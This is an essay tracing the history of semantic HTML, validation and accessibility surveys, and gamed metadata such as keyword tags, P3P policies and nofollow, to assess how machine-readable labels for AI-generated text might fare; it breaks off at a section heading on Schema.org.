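# What the history of semantic HTML says about machine-readable labels for AI-generated text

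## What it means to separate content from presentation

HTML (HyperText Markup Language) is the format of nearly every web page. In semantic HTML, the author tags each part of a page according to what it is, such as a heading, a list or a navigation menu, and separate styling rules control its appearance. Since the 1990s, the bodies that maintain HTML have asked authors to work this way so that programs as well as people can use a page. Compliance has been poor. Governments and standards groups now want text made with AI to carry a mark that programs can detect. Any such mark is an AI label. Semantic HTML and AI labels both depend on people adding information for machines to read, and semantic HTML has been around long enough for its record to help predict how AI labels will fare.

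### Markup, elements and attributes

Markup is information about a text that a writer adds to the text itself. In HTML it consists of tags in angle brackets, which browsers act on but do not display. The tag `<p>` opens a paragraph and `</p>` closes it; the two tags and everything between them make up an element. An attribute is a named value inside the opening tag. For example, the attribute `lang` in `<p lang="fr">` records that the paragraph is in French.

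The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which published the HTML standard for many years, defined the meaning of each HTML element and attribute. In the W3C (2011) draft, the element `ol` represents an ordered list, and page authors must not use it for anything else. A later draft, W3C's *3.2 Elements* (2012), explains that misuse "prevents software from correctly processing the page". A page that follows all the standard's rules, including those about meaning, conforms to the standard.

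The thinking behind these rules is older than the web. In 1987 Coombs, Renear and DeRose, in *Markup Systems and the Future of Scholarly Text Processing*, sorted markup into six types. Punctuation is one. Another is referential markup, a code that stands for something stored elsewhere, and a third is metamarkup, which defines other markup. The remaining three compete for the same job, and the paper shows each of them handling one long quotation from Milton:

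- With presentational markup, the writer indents and spaces the quotation by hand, so that a reader can see what it is.
- With procedural markup, the writer types commands to the formatting program. The string `.sk 3 a;.in +10 -10;.ls 0;.cp 2` means roughly: skip three lines, indent ten columns on both sides, switch to single spacing, and start a new page if fewer than two lines remain.
- With descriptive markup, the writer puts `<lq>` before the quotation and `</lq>` after it. A separate set of rules determines how long quotations look.

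Procedural markup means "do X", in the paper's wording, and descriptive markup means "this is an X". The difference mattered in 1984, when the Modern Language Association changed its layout for long quotations. Scholars who had typed `.sk 3 a` before their quotations had to inspect every occurrence of the command, because it might also precede other kinds of text, while those who had typed `<lq>` had to change only one rule.

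Web authors call descriptive markup "semantic markup." They use "presentational markup" for both of the other kinds, meaning any tag or styling that specifies only how content should look.

### One article, written twice

Suppose a local news site reports that a bridge will close. Its developer could build the page from `div` and `span`, containers that have no meaning of their own. The `class` attribute gives a container a name that styling rules can refer to.

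```html
<div class="menu">
  <span onclick="location='/'">Home</span>
  <span onclick="location='/news'">News</span>
</div>
<div class="huge">Mill Bridge closes on Monday</div>
<div>Engineers will replace two cables.</div>
<div class="large">Detours</div>
<div>Buses will cross at Ferry Road.</div>
```

Or the developer could use elements with defined meanings:

```html
<nav>
  <a href="/">Home</a>
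  <a href="/news">News</a>
</nav>
<article>
  <h1>Mill Bridge closes on Monday</h1>
  <p>Engineers will replace two cables.</p>
  <h2>Detours</h2>
  <p>Buses will cross at Ferry Road.</p>
</article>
```

With suitable styling, a sighted visitor using a mouse will see no difference between the two pages. (A visitor who presses the Tab key to move from link to link will notice at once, because browsers do not treat a plain `span` as a stop.)

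A search crawler, the program that collects pages for a search engine, finds the same words in both pages but not the same links. Barry Adams, a consultant to news publishers, writes in Search Engine Journal's *Why Semantic HTML Matters For SEO And AI* that an `a` element with an `href` address is the only kind of link Google will definitely follow, so the crawler may not follow any links from the `div` page. The `h1` also shows where the article begins. Google can partly make up for missing tags by rendering pages, which means running their code and computing their layout as a browser would. According to Adams, the crawlers behind ChatGPT and Perplexity work from the raw HTML without running a page's scripts.

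The gap is widest for a screen reader, a program that speaks a page aloud to blind users. It works from the accessibility tree, an outline that the browser builds automatically from the page's elements, in which each item has a role (link, heading, button) and a name. *TimeWarp*, a 2026 study that tests AI agents on past versions of websites, prints the tree of an old Wikipedia home page beside its HTML and a screenshot. In a simplified form of *TimeWarp* (2026)'s notation, the two bridge pages come out like this:

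```
div page                               semantic page

text 'Home'                            navigation
text 'News'                              link 'Home'
text 'Mill Bridge closes on Monday'      link 'News'
text 'Engineers will replace...'       article
text 'Detours'                           heading 1 'Mill Bridge closes...'
text 'Buses will cross...'               paragraph 'Engineers will...'

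heading 2 'Detours'

paragraph 'Buses will cross...'
```

A blind reader can jump from heading to heading on the semantic page but has to listen to the `div` page from the top. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026) describes a second way to get an accurate tree, using ARIA attributes, which let the page's author assign roles explicitly, as in `<div role="heading">`. This repairs the tree, but the author still has to add the attributes.

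An AI agent, meaning a program in which a language model operates web pages on a user's behalf, receives different information about a page depending on its design. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes agents that work from screenshots, agents that work from the HTML or the browser's tree of elements, and agents that work from the accessibility tree. In the last two designs, as *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains, the surrounding code assigns each element a number, the model outputs something like `click [1582]`, and the code carries out the click. A model asked to open the news page would find a numbered link called "News" in the semantic page's tree but only the word in the other page's tree, unless the surrounding code separately flags elements that respond to clicks. An agent that works from screenshots picks coordinates on the screen, and for it the two bridge pages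 are identical.

The accessibility tree appeals to agent builders because it is short. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a form field, "Total Weight (kg)", that took more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of the tree. It also warns that the developers of many live sites never did the extra work that a complete tree requires. *Region4Web* (2026) uses the tree to divide a page into regions, and identifies non-semantic markup as a limit on how well this works.

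Stronger models seem to need the accessibility tree's summary of a page less. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that on a benchmark of workplace web tasks, the more capable models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better with full HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse with full HTML. The HTML also contained layout information, so the result does not show whether the tags or the layout helped.

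### From SGML to HTML5

Descriptive markup came to the web from publishing. Charles Goldfarb and colleagues at IBM developed the Generalized Markup Language, and its successor, SGML, became an international standard, ISO 8879, in 1986. SGML is a system for defining markup languages. According to a working paper for the Text Encoding Initiative, a project on encoding scholarly texts, an annex to the standard includes an argument for descriptive markup.

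HTML borrowed SGML's angle brackets in the early 1990s. According to W3C (2015), its original purpose was mainly "semantically describing scientific documents", although every version has included a tag for italics, which describes appearance. As the web spread beyond research, designers wanted more control over appearance, and in 1995 the browser company Netscape introduced the `font` element, which sets typeface, size and colour. HTML 3.2 added it to the standard in January 1997. Designers also arranged pages with invisible tables and transparent images, which did not describe the content.

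The intended remedy was Cascading Style Sheets (CSS), which W3C had already published in December 1996. CSS keeps styling rules separate from the text, so one line, `h1 { color: red }`, turns every main heading on a site red. A year later HTML 4 deprecated `font` and `center`, meaning that they stayed in the standard for the time being but authors were told to stop using them. Both are obsolete in the current standard.

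CSS let authors separate content from presentation without adding any meaning. The `div` version of the bridge article contains no fonts or colours, and a style sheet controls its entire look, but a machine still cannot tell its headline from its body text. HTML5, which W3C finished in October 2014, addressed this problem with elements for the parts of a page that authors had been building out of `div`: `article`, `section`, `nav`, `aside`, `header`, `footer` and `main`.

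### The argument from experience

From this history one can build a pessimistic case about AI labels:

1. Semantic markup asks authors for work that mainly benefits other people's machines.
2. So most authors omitted it or got it wrong, and engineers built machines that do without it or discount it.
3. An AI label asks the same work of the same people.
4. So AI labels will be too patchy to rely on.

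Several writers published parts of this case separately. The best-known precursor of step 2 is Cory Doctorow's 2001 essay "Metacrap", which attacks a wider plan to describe the whole web in machine-readable terms. According to Two-Bit History's *Semantic Web* (2018), Doctorow expected most users to supply either no metadata (data describing other data) or misleading metadata designed to draw clicks. The web developer Terence Eden comes closest to the full comparison in *Metadata for AI Generated Outputs*, which treats the AI label as a problem of choosing the right HTML and tries out quotation elements, a language tag and `samp`, the element for output from another program. Eden doesn't share the pessimistic conclusion, granting that any such label may be "gamed or ignored" but expecting it to be useful enough to catch on.

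Coombs and colleagues would have disputed step 1. They held that descriptive markup is the easiest kind for the author, since anyone who has recognised a footnote already knows what to call it, whereas the other kinds also require remembering how footnotes should look. They also listed benefits to the author, including files that survive a change of style, automatic outlines and quick rearrangement. But most of these require only consistent names, which can be private. A web author who writes `<div class="headline">` throughout a site can restyle every headline with one rule and gets nearly every benefit the 1987 paper described for a solitary writer. Replacing the private name with the shared `h1`, as HTML prescribes, mostly helps other people's software. The main benefit to the author is search traffic. Adams points out that Google often has no time to render a news story before ranking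 it, which gives publishers a selfish reason to tag headlines properly.

The second half of step 2 is less settled than it was a few years ago, because agents have revived the demand for semantics. In June 2026 the team behind Apple's Safari browser opposed WebMCP, a proposed interface between websites and agents. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes their reasoning that an agent is "in effect, assistive technology", and that if agents struggle with a page, the fix should be made in HTML and ARIA so that disabled users benefit too. Farolino, replying to W3C's technical reviewers about a separate pathway for agents, likewise reported that their main objection was the lack of "more HTML semantics". These requests from people who build browsers and standards show that machines could use better markup, as was already clear in 1997, but not whether authors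 will supply it.

Step 3 is the most vulnerable to recent events. It applies to labels that publishers write into pages by hand. *Proposal*, by the GitHub user evayde, asked the maintainers of HTML for such a tag and conceded that "Authors need incentives to use this tag". In January 2026, a researcher asked on a W3C mailing list what publishers would gain from such disclosure beyond compliance with EU rules. Weekly (2026), who had proposed an HTML attribute for this purpose, called the subject interesting and found the incentives for consumers "more obvious". This repeats step 1, with readers and AI developers as the ones who benefit.

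But an AI company can also mark text as its model produces it, without the publisher doing anything. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) argues that the decision to disclose is therefore moving away from authors. It cites a clause of the EU's AI Act, in effect since August 2026, that requires AI providers to make their output detectable, and Anthropic's response, a watermark made of a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. HTML has no real counterpart, because no one upstream of the author ever had a legal duty to insert the headings.

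Even where step 3 holds, a missing AI label does more damage than a missing `h1`. Google's renderer and an agent working from screenshots can both identify a headline from the large type at the top of a page. The layout doesn't show whether an AI wrote the text, and Eden observes that language models are not always good at spotting text that other models wrote. If the labelling rate, the share of AI-generated texts that carry a readable label, is as low as the argument predicts, software will have much less other evidence to use than it had when authors left out heading tags.

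## How far web pages followed the rules, and how machines coped

The pessimistic case rests on the claim that most web authors left out semantic markup or used it wrongly. How true that is depends on the rule, since HTML has rules for both syntax and meaning.

Broken syntax, such as a misspelled attribute or a `div` directly inside a `table`, is the easiest failure to find, because a validator, a program that compares a page with the standard's grammar, catches it. Misused elements are harder to find. The standard forbids using a `table` for layout, because the element is for data, but a validator cannot determine whether a cell contains data or a menu. Missing semantics, as in the `div` version of the bridge article, are harder still, because that page breaks no rules. The standard advises authors to prefer more specific elements but does not require them, so a page can pass every check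 and give an automated reader almost no information about what its parts are.

Leaving out an AI label is like leaving out semantic markup. The rest of the page stays correct, and no validator will report the omission.

### How a browser reads a broken page

Suppose the developer of the bridge article adds a bus timetable and puts a sentence in the wrong place:

```html
<table>
  <div>Buses will cross at Ferry Road.</div>
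  <tr><td>Route 4<td>every 10 minutes
</table>
```

The browser's parser, which turns HTML text into a tree of elements, handles this as follows:

1. It cuts the text into tokens: opening tags, closing tags and runs of characters.
2. At `<table>` it opens a table and adds it to a list of elements that are still open.
3. At `<div>` it records an error, since a table can directly contain only rows, captions and a few other things. It keeps the `div` anyway and inserts it into the tree just before the table, with the sentence inside.
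4. At `<tr>` it creates a row group, `tbody`, which the developer never typed, and puts the row and its first cell there.
5. At the second `<td>` it closes the first cell and opens another. This is not an error, because HTML lets authors omit `</td>`.
6. At `</table>` it closes everything still open inside the table, and then the table.

```
div     'Buses will cross at Ferry Road.'
table
  tbody
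    tr
      td  'Route 4'
      td  'every 10 minutes'
```

Every current browser builds this tree. The sentence appears above the timetable, and would do so even if the developer had closed the last row with `</tr>` and typed the sentence after it. pepelsbey.dev's *Jumping HTML tags. Another reason to validate your markup* collects similar cases, including table cells outside any table, whose tags the browser drops.

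SGML, the formal basis of early HTML, did not specify how to handle errors, so each browser company devised its own repairs. Tuts+, a web design tutorial site, counts this among the most important reasons why browsers displayed the same site differently.

### The attempt to make browsers strict

In response, W3C wanted browsers to stop repairing pages. In January 2000 it published XHTML 1.0, a version of HTML 4 written in XML, the simplified successor to SGML. XML requires a program to halt normal processing when it meets a syntax error. A browser reading the timetable as XHTML would reach `</table>` with a cell still open and show the visitor an error message. The misplaced `div`, the snippet's only real error in HTML, would not have triggered the message, because XML's basic syntax has no rules about what a table may contain.

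Few visitors ever saw such a message. Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, could not display pages sent as XHTML until version 9 in 2011, so authors sent their XHTML as ordinary HTML, and browsers parsed it as tolerantly as any other page. In 2000, Mozilla's developers tried a milder approach, a mode that enforced stricter HTML rules on certain pages, but they removed it after two months because it broke too many existing sites.

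In 2004 people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded a group called the WHATWG to extend existing HTML. Its members worked out how browsers were already repairing pages and wrote rules that define a result for any input, however broken. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, for example, has a section on misnested tags such as `<b><i></b></i>`. The rules became part of HTML5, and W3C let its XHTML 2 group lapse. When Opera adopted the specified parser, a fifth of its bugs with existing sites disappeared. The rules still permit a browser to give up at the first error, but according to *The HTML parser*, no browser does.

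Strict parsing has several advantages. A tolerant browser hides mistakes from the page's author, who could fix them, whereas programmers have long accepted compilers that reject faulty code until they fix it. Strict parsers are also much simpler, and safer in one respect. If a site's security filter and a visitor's browser repair the same broken markup differently, an attacker can sometimes slip a script past the filter.

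The problem with strictness is that the error message appears to the reader, who can do nothing about it except switch to a browser that shows the page. The author isn't always to blame either, because a visitor's comment or an advertiser's code can break a page that was correct when it went up. Strictness would also have enforced only the syntax, and the `div` version of the bridge article is already acceptable XML.

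These objections are weaker for a new format, which has no old pages to protect. Programs could ignore malformed AI labels from the start, and visitors would still see the page. But this would only encourage correct labelling among publishers who had already decided to label. Programs that were strict about missing labels would have to reject unlabelled pages, including everything people wrote without AI.

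### What the surveys counted

The largest early survey of web page syntax was *MAMA*, by the browser company Opera. In January 2008 it ran W3C's validator on 3.5 million pages from about 3 million domains, and 4.13% passed. Two earlier studies had found pass rates of 0.71% in 2001 and 2.58% in 2006. Only about a fifth of the home pages of W3C's own member companies passed.

In the MAMA survey, 13.4% of the pages that declared themselves XHTML were valid. Many of the others would probably have failed to open in a strict browser, but not all, since the most common errors across the survey were unknown or missing attributes, which an XML parser accepts.

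The pass rate depended heavily on the software that made the page. About 82% of pages from Apple's iWeb passed, against 0.6% of the 347,095 pages from Microsoft FrontPage. Most users of both programs never looked at the HTML, so the gap presumably reflects the companies' engineering more than their customers' care. At least for syntax, much of the blame that the pessimistic case puts on authors belongs to a few toolmakers. If publishing software or chatbots attach AI labels by default, the habits of individual writers may matter less than the HTML record suggests.

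W3C invited authors to display a badge on pages that had passed validation, but Opera found that slightly fewer than half of the pages with a badge were still valid. Opera concluded that the badges should perhaps go, since pages change after their authors check them. An AI label written into a page by hand can go stale in the same way if an editor rewrites the text and forgets to update the label. Opera's conclusion was a little harsh, because a page with a badge was still about twelve times as likely to be valid as a page picked at random.

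Valid HTML is still rare. In September 2026, Meiert (2026) checked the home pages of 200 of the world's most visited sites and found two without errors. The median page had 27 errors, down from 55.5 a year earlier. The developers of these sites are well paid and the errors are easy to fix, but they gain little by fixing them because every browser makes the same repairs. Google doesn't rank valid pages higher either, according to remarks by its search advocate John Mueller, as reported by the marketing agency Stan Ventures.

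For a blind visitor, the meaning of the markup matters far more than its validity. In the best-known accessibility survey, the WebAIM Million, the Utah accessibility group WebAIM runs its checker every February on the home pages of the million most popular sites, after their scripts and styles have loaded, and counts failures against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). In 2026 it found failures on 95.9% of pages, up from 94.8% in 2025 (McSaveney, 2026, *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*). The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 (WebAIM, 2026, *tolerating inaccessibility*). The failure rate was 97.8% in 2019 (Ott, 2026, *This, Still Not for Everyone*), so it fell by less than two percentage points in seven years. Inner pages seem no better than home pages. *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026* (Davies, 2026) found failures on 96% of 59,400 product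 pages from online shops.

The 95.9% figure is misleading as evidence about semantic markup, because the most common failure, low-contrast text, is a matter of colour. It accounted for 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page in WebAIM (2025). Pages have also grown, from an average of 1,257 elements in WebAIM's 2025 count to 1,437 in 2026, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026). That works out to slightly fewer errors per element than before, but WebAIM distrusts the ratio because extra `div` and `span` elements lower it without removing any errors.

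The other large survey covers more sites. HTTP Archive (2025), a project that records the technical make-up of the web, used a July 2025 crawl for its latest yearly *Web Almanac*. The chapter *Accessibility* (2025) draws on a crawl of 17 million sites, including inner pages, and uses Google's Lighthouse checker. The median score was just over 85%. This is compatible with WebAIM's result, which sounds far worse, because Lighthouse gives credit for each check a page passes, while WebAIM's headline figure counts every page with at least one failure. Both surveys miss many errors. HTTP Archive cites a comparison in which every automated tool caught fewer than half of them.

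The details in the two surveys say more about semantics than their totals do:

| Markup | How common | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A navigation region (`nav` or its ARIA equivalent) | 71% of pages | HTTP Archive, 2025 |
| A main region (`main` or its ARIA equivalent) | 47% of pages | HTTP Archive, 2025 |
| At least one heading | 90% of home pages | WebAIM, 2025 |
| A skipped heading level, such as `h2` to `h4` | 41.8% of home pages | Agiledrop, 2026 |
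| Form fields without any name a screen reader can use | 25% of fields | HTTP Archive, 2025 |
| Tables with valid data-table markup | 17% of tables | WebAIM, 2025 |

Most pages have headings and a marked menu, so it is too strong to say that most authors omitted semantic markup. This is probably because a developer puts these into a site's template once and every page inherits them. The record is worse for form fields and tables, where somebody has to think about each item. Software that fills such gaps automatically can produce useless markup. For example, about 8.5% of image descriptions end in a file extension like `.jpg`, typically because an authoring tool inserted the file name.

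### Why pages with ARIA have more errors

ARIA lets authors supply the semantics that their elements lack, but pages that use it have more errors on average than pages that don't. In 2025 WebAIM counted an average of 57 errors on home pages with ARIA and 27 on those without. In 2026 the figures were 59.1 and 42, while the use of ARIA attributes grew by 27%.

This correlation comes from comparing different pages. A site with pop-up dialogs, drop-down menus and a shopping basket needs more ARIA than a plain page, and it also has more room for other errors, such as low-contrast text, which ARIA doesn't affect. WebAIM warns that complexity may explain the difference. The 2026 data also suggest other causes, because errors on pages without ARIA rose by 15 in one year (though the set of pages without it also changed). A proper test would compare pages of similar size and function, or the same page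 before and after its developers added ARIA.

Some of the harm comes from ARIA itself. In 2025, 35% of menus declared with `role="menu"` created barriers because developers had left out other markup and keyboard behaviour that the role requires. Screen readers then announce these elements as menus, but they do not work as menus.

WebAIM suggested that the worse results in 2026 partly reflect "automated or AI-assisted coding practices", and McSaveney argues that coding tools add accessibility attributes too freely. A benchmark called AIMAC gives some indirect support for this. Its prompts ask AI models to build pages without mentioning accessibility, and according to Agiledrop, some models produce fairly clean HTML while others make serious errors. WebAIM cannot sort its million pages by whether AI wrote the code because, as HTTP Archive observes, there is no standard way to tell. Reliable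 AI labels on code would let WebAIM check whether AI contributed to the worse results.

### The longdesc attribute

HTML 4 provided two attributes for describing an image. `alt` holds a short text, and `longdesc` held the address of a page with a longer description, such as the figures behind a chart. 456 Berea Street's *No longdesc attribute in HTML5* says `longdesc` was for describing images to "non-sighted users in detail". Most browsers showed nothing on screen for it, so an author who mistyped the address or later moved the description would see no change in the page.

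A post on the WHATWG's blog, "The longdesc lottery", made the `longdesc` attribute notorious. In the version that circulated on mailing lists, page authors used it on about 0.1% of images and got it wrong over 99% of the time. Defenders disputed the error rate. Jewett (2009), in *longdesc*, thought the usage figure was roughly right and saw nothing wrong with it, since few images need a long description. On CNN's front page, at most one of 137 images did. Jewett (2008), who cited the error rate as 96%, argued that some of the values counted as errors were good descriptions that page authors had typed into the attribute in place of an address. A program could have read them aloud. Gregor (2009), in *longdesc*, added that MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, had generated bogus values "all over the place" until August 2007. McCathie Nevile, who looked at Opera's data about a year after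 the post, thought the true picture might be twice as good.

W3C's working group left the `longdesc` attribute out of HTML5 in 2010. W3C revived it in a separate specification in 2015, but under the current HTML standard it is obsolete and authors should use an ordinary link instead, which everyone can see.

Visibility and effort seem to explain much of why some metadata lasts and some decays. About 98% of sites have a `title`, which appears in the browser tab. The language attribute is invisible, but a developer sets it once in a template, and 86% of sites have a valid one. An AI label hidden in a page's code would be as invisible as `longdesc`, and its correct value, unlike a site's language, can change from one article to the next. MediaWiki's bogus values suggest that filling in metadata automatically helps only if somebody looks at the output.

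### What machines did instead

The makers of automated readers learned to work from whatever authors supplied. Google renders pages to see their layout, and reader modes, which strip a page down to its article, rely on rules of thumb. Readability, the Mozilla library behind Firefox's reader view, works roughly like this:

1. Discard blocks whose private class names contain words such as "menu", "sidebar" or "footer".
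2. Give each remaining paragraph of 25 characters or more a score, with extra points for commas and for length.
3. Add the score to the element that contains the paragraph, and half of it to the next element out.
4. Reduce each container's total according to how much of its text consists of links.
5. Take the container with the highest total as the article, along with any similar neighbours.

The first step treats class names as unofficial semantics. HTML gives no meaning to `class="menu"` in the `div` version of the bridge article, but enough developers chose the same obvious names that Mozilla could use them. The method is less reliable on pages with little prose, where a caption or a cookie notice can be mistaken for the story.

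AI agents can bypass markup by working from screenshots, but those that use the accessibility tree miss any information it lacks. Better markup probably makes these agents more successful when they run on weaker models, but the evidence is indirect, because the experiments in *Read More, Think More* varied how much of each page the model received and did not change the pages themselves. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks on two versions of a site, like the two bridge pages, and compare how often it succeeded.

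Publishers may start writing for agents before anyone has made that measurement. On 21 October 2026 W3C published a discussion paper on the web in the AI era. According to Accessibility.build's *W3C’s AI Era Paper* (2026), the discussion paper puts accessibility for people first and warns against bending ARIA to suit agents. Screen readers speak ARIA labels aloud, so a blind visitor would hear any text a publisher put there for agents.

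## When metadata was honest and when it was gamed

Hardly any of the errors in those surveys, such as skipped heading levels and mistyped attributes, benefited the people who made them. But when a machine uses metadata to decide something authors care about, such as how high a page ranks, some authors will write whatever gets the result they want. Their markup may still be valid.

### Doctorow's seven objections

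Doctorow (2001), in *Metacrap*, had a particular plan in mind, one popular among enthusiasts for XML. The makers of washing machines would agree on a shared vocabulary for size, energy consumption and price, and every maker would publish its catalogue in that vocabulary. A shopper's software could then search all the catalogues at once. Doctorow called this a "pipe-dream" and gave seven reasons:

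1. People lie, because they compete for customers and attention.
2. People are lazy. Music files on Napster, a file-sharing service, often lacked a title, although adding one took a single click.
3. People are careless even when it costs them money. Sellers on eBay listed "Plam Pilots", which buyers searching for Palm Pilots never found.
4. People misjudge themselves. Families who kept viewing diaries for the ratings company Nielsen reported more highbrow television than set-top boxes later recorded.
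5. Vocabularies favour somebody. A maker of small, efficient machines would put energy consumption at the top of the scheme, and a maker of flashy ones would put colour.
6. Any yardstick favours the products that happen to score well on it.
7. Reasonable people describe the same thing differently.

Doctorow's examples of lying include the porn links that turned up in ordinary searches on AltaVista, an early search engine. The essay is a polemic and relies on anecdotes rather than counts. Laziness, carelessness and self-deception produce errors in all directions, which better software can reduce, but lies all err in the same direction, and better software helps liars too. The last three objections would apply to AI labels even if every publisher were honest, since two editors could disagree about whether an article counts as AI-generated when a model drafted two of its paragraphs.

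Doctorow still saw a use for metadata, but recommended the kind people create unintentionally. Google, for example, ranked pages partly by counting the links that pointed to them, and Doctorow thought such evidence "far more reliable" than descriptions people write in order to be found.

### The keywords tag

In the 1990s an author could list search terms for a page in a tag that browsers do not display. For the bridge article it might have looked like this:

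```html
<meta name="keywords" content="Mill Bridge, roadworks, detour, bus 4">
```

The article never mentions roadworks, so the tag could have brought in a reader who searched for that word. Such tags were useful because search engines of the time, as Google (2009) explained, judged pages only by their content and ignored links from other sites. But someone with an unrelated page could copy the list, or add the names of celebrities or competitors, without visitors ever seeing it. Google began to disregard the tag because of this abuse, and in September 2009 it announced that the tag had no effect on its web ranking.

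By then Google had ignored the keywords tag for years. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *News Flash* (2009), one reason for the announcement was that people were still suing each other over the tag. Google's post gives an example in which Bob copies the keywords from Alice's site and adds her company's name. Alice has nothing to worry about, because Google ignores the keywords on both sites. In a later note on the post, Google confirms that it still does not support the tag.

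Honest authors lost the use of the keywords tag along with those who abused it. Google could have kept only the keywords that appeared in the page's text, but those added little. The useful keywords were those missing from the page, and a program could not easily check them.

The tag may have done better where nobody had a motive to abuse it. Google's Search Appliance, a product for searching a company's own documents, could still match keywords in meta tags, and employees rarely compete for rank in such searches. Google's post doesn't report how well this matching worked, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

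Another hidden summary, the description tag, has survived on the open web. About 67% of pages have one, according to Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025). Google sometimes shows the description under a page's title in search results but doesn't use it to rank pages. A misleading description might still attract clicks, but searchers can compare it with the page.

### P3P and the cookie filter

In 2002 W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which let websites describe their privacy practices in a form browsers could process. The full version was an XML file, but a site could also send a row of short codes, called a compact policy, with a cookie (a small record stored in the visitor's browser). For example, in the compact policy `CAO PSA OUR`, `CAO` means visitors can see their contact details and some of the other information the site holds on them. `PSA` means the site does research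 on visitors using ID codes not linked to their identities, and `OUR` means only the company and its helpers receive the data.

Microsoft gave site owners a strong reason to adopt P3P. At the default setting, versions 6 to 8 of Internet Explorer handled cookies roughly like this:

1. If a cookie came from a third party, such as an advertiser on the page, and had no compact policy, the browser rejected it.
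2. If there was a policy, the browser searched it for combinations of codes meaning that the site collected personal data without letting visitors opt in or out.
3. If it found one, it rejected a third-party cookie, and it deleted a cookie from the visited site itself at the end of the session.
4. If it found none, it accepted the cookie.

The browser skipped codes it did not recognise and never checked that the required ones were present. It therefore blocked an advertiser's cookies if the advertiser sent no codes or truthfully sent ones the browser rejected, and accepted them if the advertiser sent almost anything else. Facebook's entire policy in 2009 was the made-up code `HONK`, and Amazon's in 2010 was `AMZN`.

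These examples come from Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, a study at Carnegie Mellon University. They started from 55,636 web addresses. Most came from the records of a search engine that had already found compact policies there, and the rest were holders of a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe, the 100 most-visited sites and 75 advertising networks. In August 2010 a crawler obtained compact policies from 33,139 of the addresses. Comparing each one with the site's real practices would have taken far too long, so the team wrote a program to find three kinds of fault that are detectable from the codes alone:

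- Required codes were missing from 19.3% of the policies.
- Codes that do not exist, or that had an illegal suffix, appeared in 11.6%.
- Some codes contradicted each other. In the most common case, at 12.0%, a site declared that it analysed identified individuals but listed no data that could identify them.

In all, 11,176 policies (34%) had at least one fault. Only 21% of the sites had the full policy that P3P required alongside the compact one. Internet Explorer would have accepted 99% of the policies.

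P3P sites used codes to declare their practices, so leaving out a code amounted to denying the practice it stood for. A site that listed no categories of data was formally declaring that it collected none.

The 34% figure is a minimum for the share of false policies, because the program could not detect policies that were well formed but false. It overstates the share of operators at fault, because six domains, most of them hosts of many small sites, produced nearly 40% of the faulty policies. Counted by domain, the share was 23.7%.

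Some faults were clearly accidents, such as `OPT` for `OTP`. Many more came from copying. The policy `CAO PSA OUR`, which lacks required codes, appeared 2,756 times, and Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's own support site. Microsoft recommended it to site owners when Internet Explorer mistook their framed pages for a third party's. Many who pasted it in probably thought they were fixing a bug, and in a sense they were, but visitors still got a false statement.

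A blog post published by O'Reilly openly offered a policy that "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used it. Leon and colleagues' program found no errors in the policy. They then read the privacy policies of 30 of these sites by hand. Fifteen had no readable policy, and none of the other fifteen had one that properly matched the codes.

Leon and colleagues thought that errors would fall if Internet Explorer rejected malformed policies, but conceded that less detectable errors might replace them. The O'Reilly policy supports that concession, because a stricter browser would have rejected `HONK` but accepted O'Reilly's policy. Facebook's administrators could have switched to a similar one within minutes.

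The law might have deterred false policies. In January 2002 Cranor (2002), who helped design P3P, warned a W3C mailing list about a proposal to send an acceptable policy with an extra code that in effect meant "just kidding". The specification did not allow unknown codes to change a policy's meaning, and many people expected the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider the trick deceptive. Regulators from several countries agreed that year that P3P policies were binding. Yet by 2010 the FTC had not acted against anyone over a machine-readable policy. In November 2015, thirteen years after the standard came out, plaintiffs suing Facebook over tracking filed the paper by Leon and colleagues as an exhibit. Microsoft dropped P3P from Windows 10, and W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

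### Nofollow and paid links

The links that Doctorow trusted didn't stay honest either. Once it was common knowledge that Google counted links, spammers began posting links to their own sites in the comment sections of other people's blogs. In 2005 Google introduced a label that a site's owner could put on a link so that it passed on no ranking credit:

```html
<a rel="nofollow" href="https://example.com">cheap flights</a>
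```

Google soon recommended the same label for advertisements and paid links. Because the label lowers the value of whatever it marks, it is the closest precedent for AI labels if readers or search engines turn out to value a text less for having one.

Whether people label honestly depends on who bears the loss. In a comment section, the blog's owner adds the label and the commenter loses the credit. The owner has no reason to leave it off, and publishing software such as WordPress adds it automatically. Honest commenters lose credit too. In 2007 the software developer Willison passed on Philipp Lenssen's suggestion that blogs remove the label after a few days, once the owner has had time to delete spam.

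The publisher who should label a paid link is also the one selling it, and an advertiser who wants ranking credit will pay less for a labelled link, or nothing. Google therefore threatens publishers with a penalty. Under its rules (Google, 2019), a publisher who leaves an obvious advertisement unmarked risks action for taking part in a link scheme, while one who marks an ordinary link as an advertisement risks, at most, that Google will not count it.

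The same announcement added two more precise labels, `sponsored` for paid links and `ugc` for links in user-generated content. Google said publishers could keep using `nofollow` for both. A month later, its employee Gary Illyes repeated that the new labels existed to help Google understand links, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2019) reported. Publishers saw little benefit in the new labels. According to the Web Almanac's SEO chapter, 32.3% of mobile pages in 2025 had at least one `nofollow` link, while about 0.5% had a `sponsored` link and the same share had a `ugc` link.

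These figures do not show what share of paid links carry a label, because nobody outside the deals knows how many paid links exist. Anyone estimating the labelling rate for AI text will have the same problem, because the total amount of AI text is also unknown.

In 2019 Google also stopped excluding every `nofollow` link from its ranking and began treating all three labels as "hints" to weigh alongside other signals. One reason was that the ignored links contained useful information, including patterns that reveal unnatural linking. Google could treat the labels as hints because it had plenty of other evidence about links.

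### Schema.org and the richer listing

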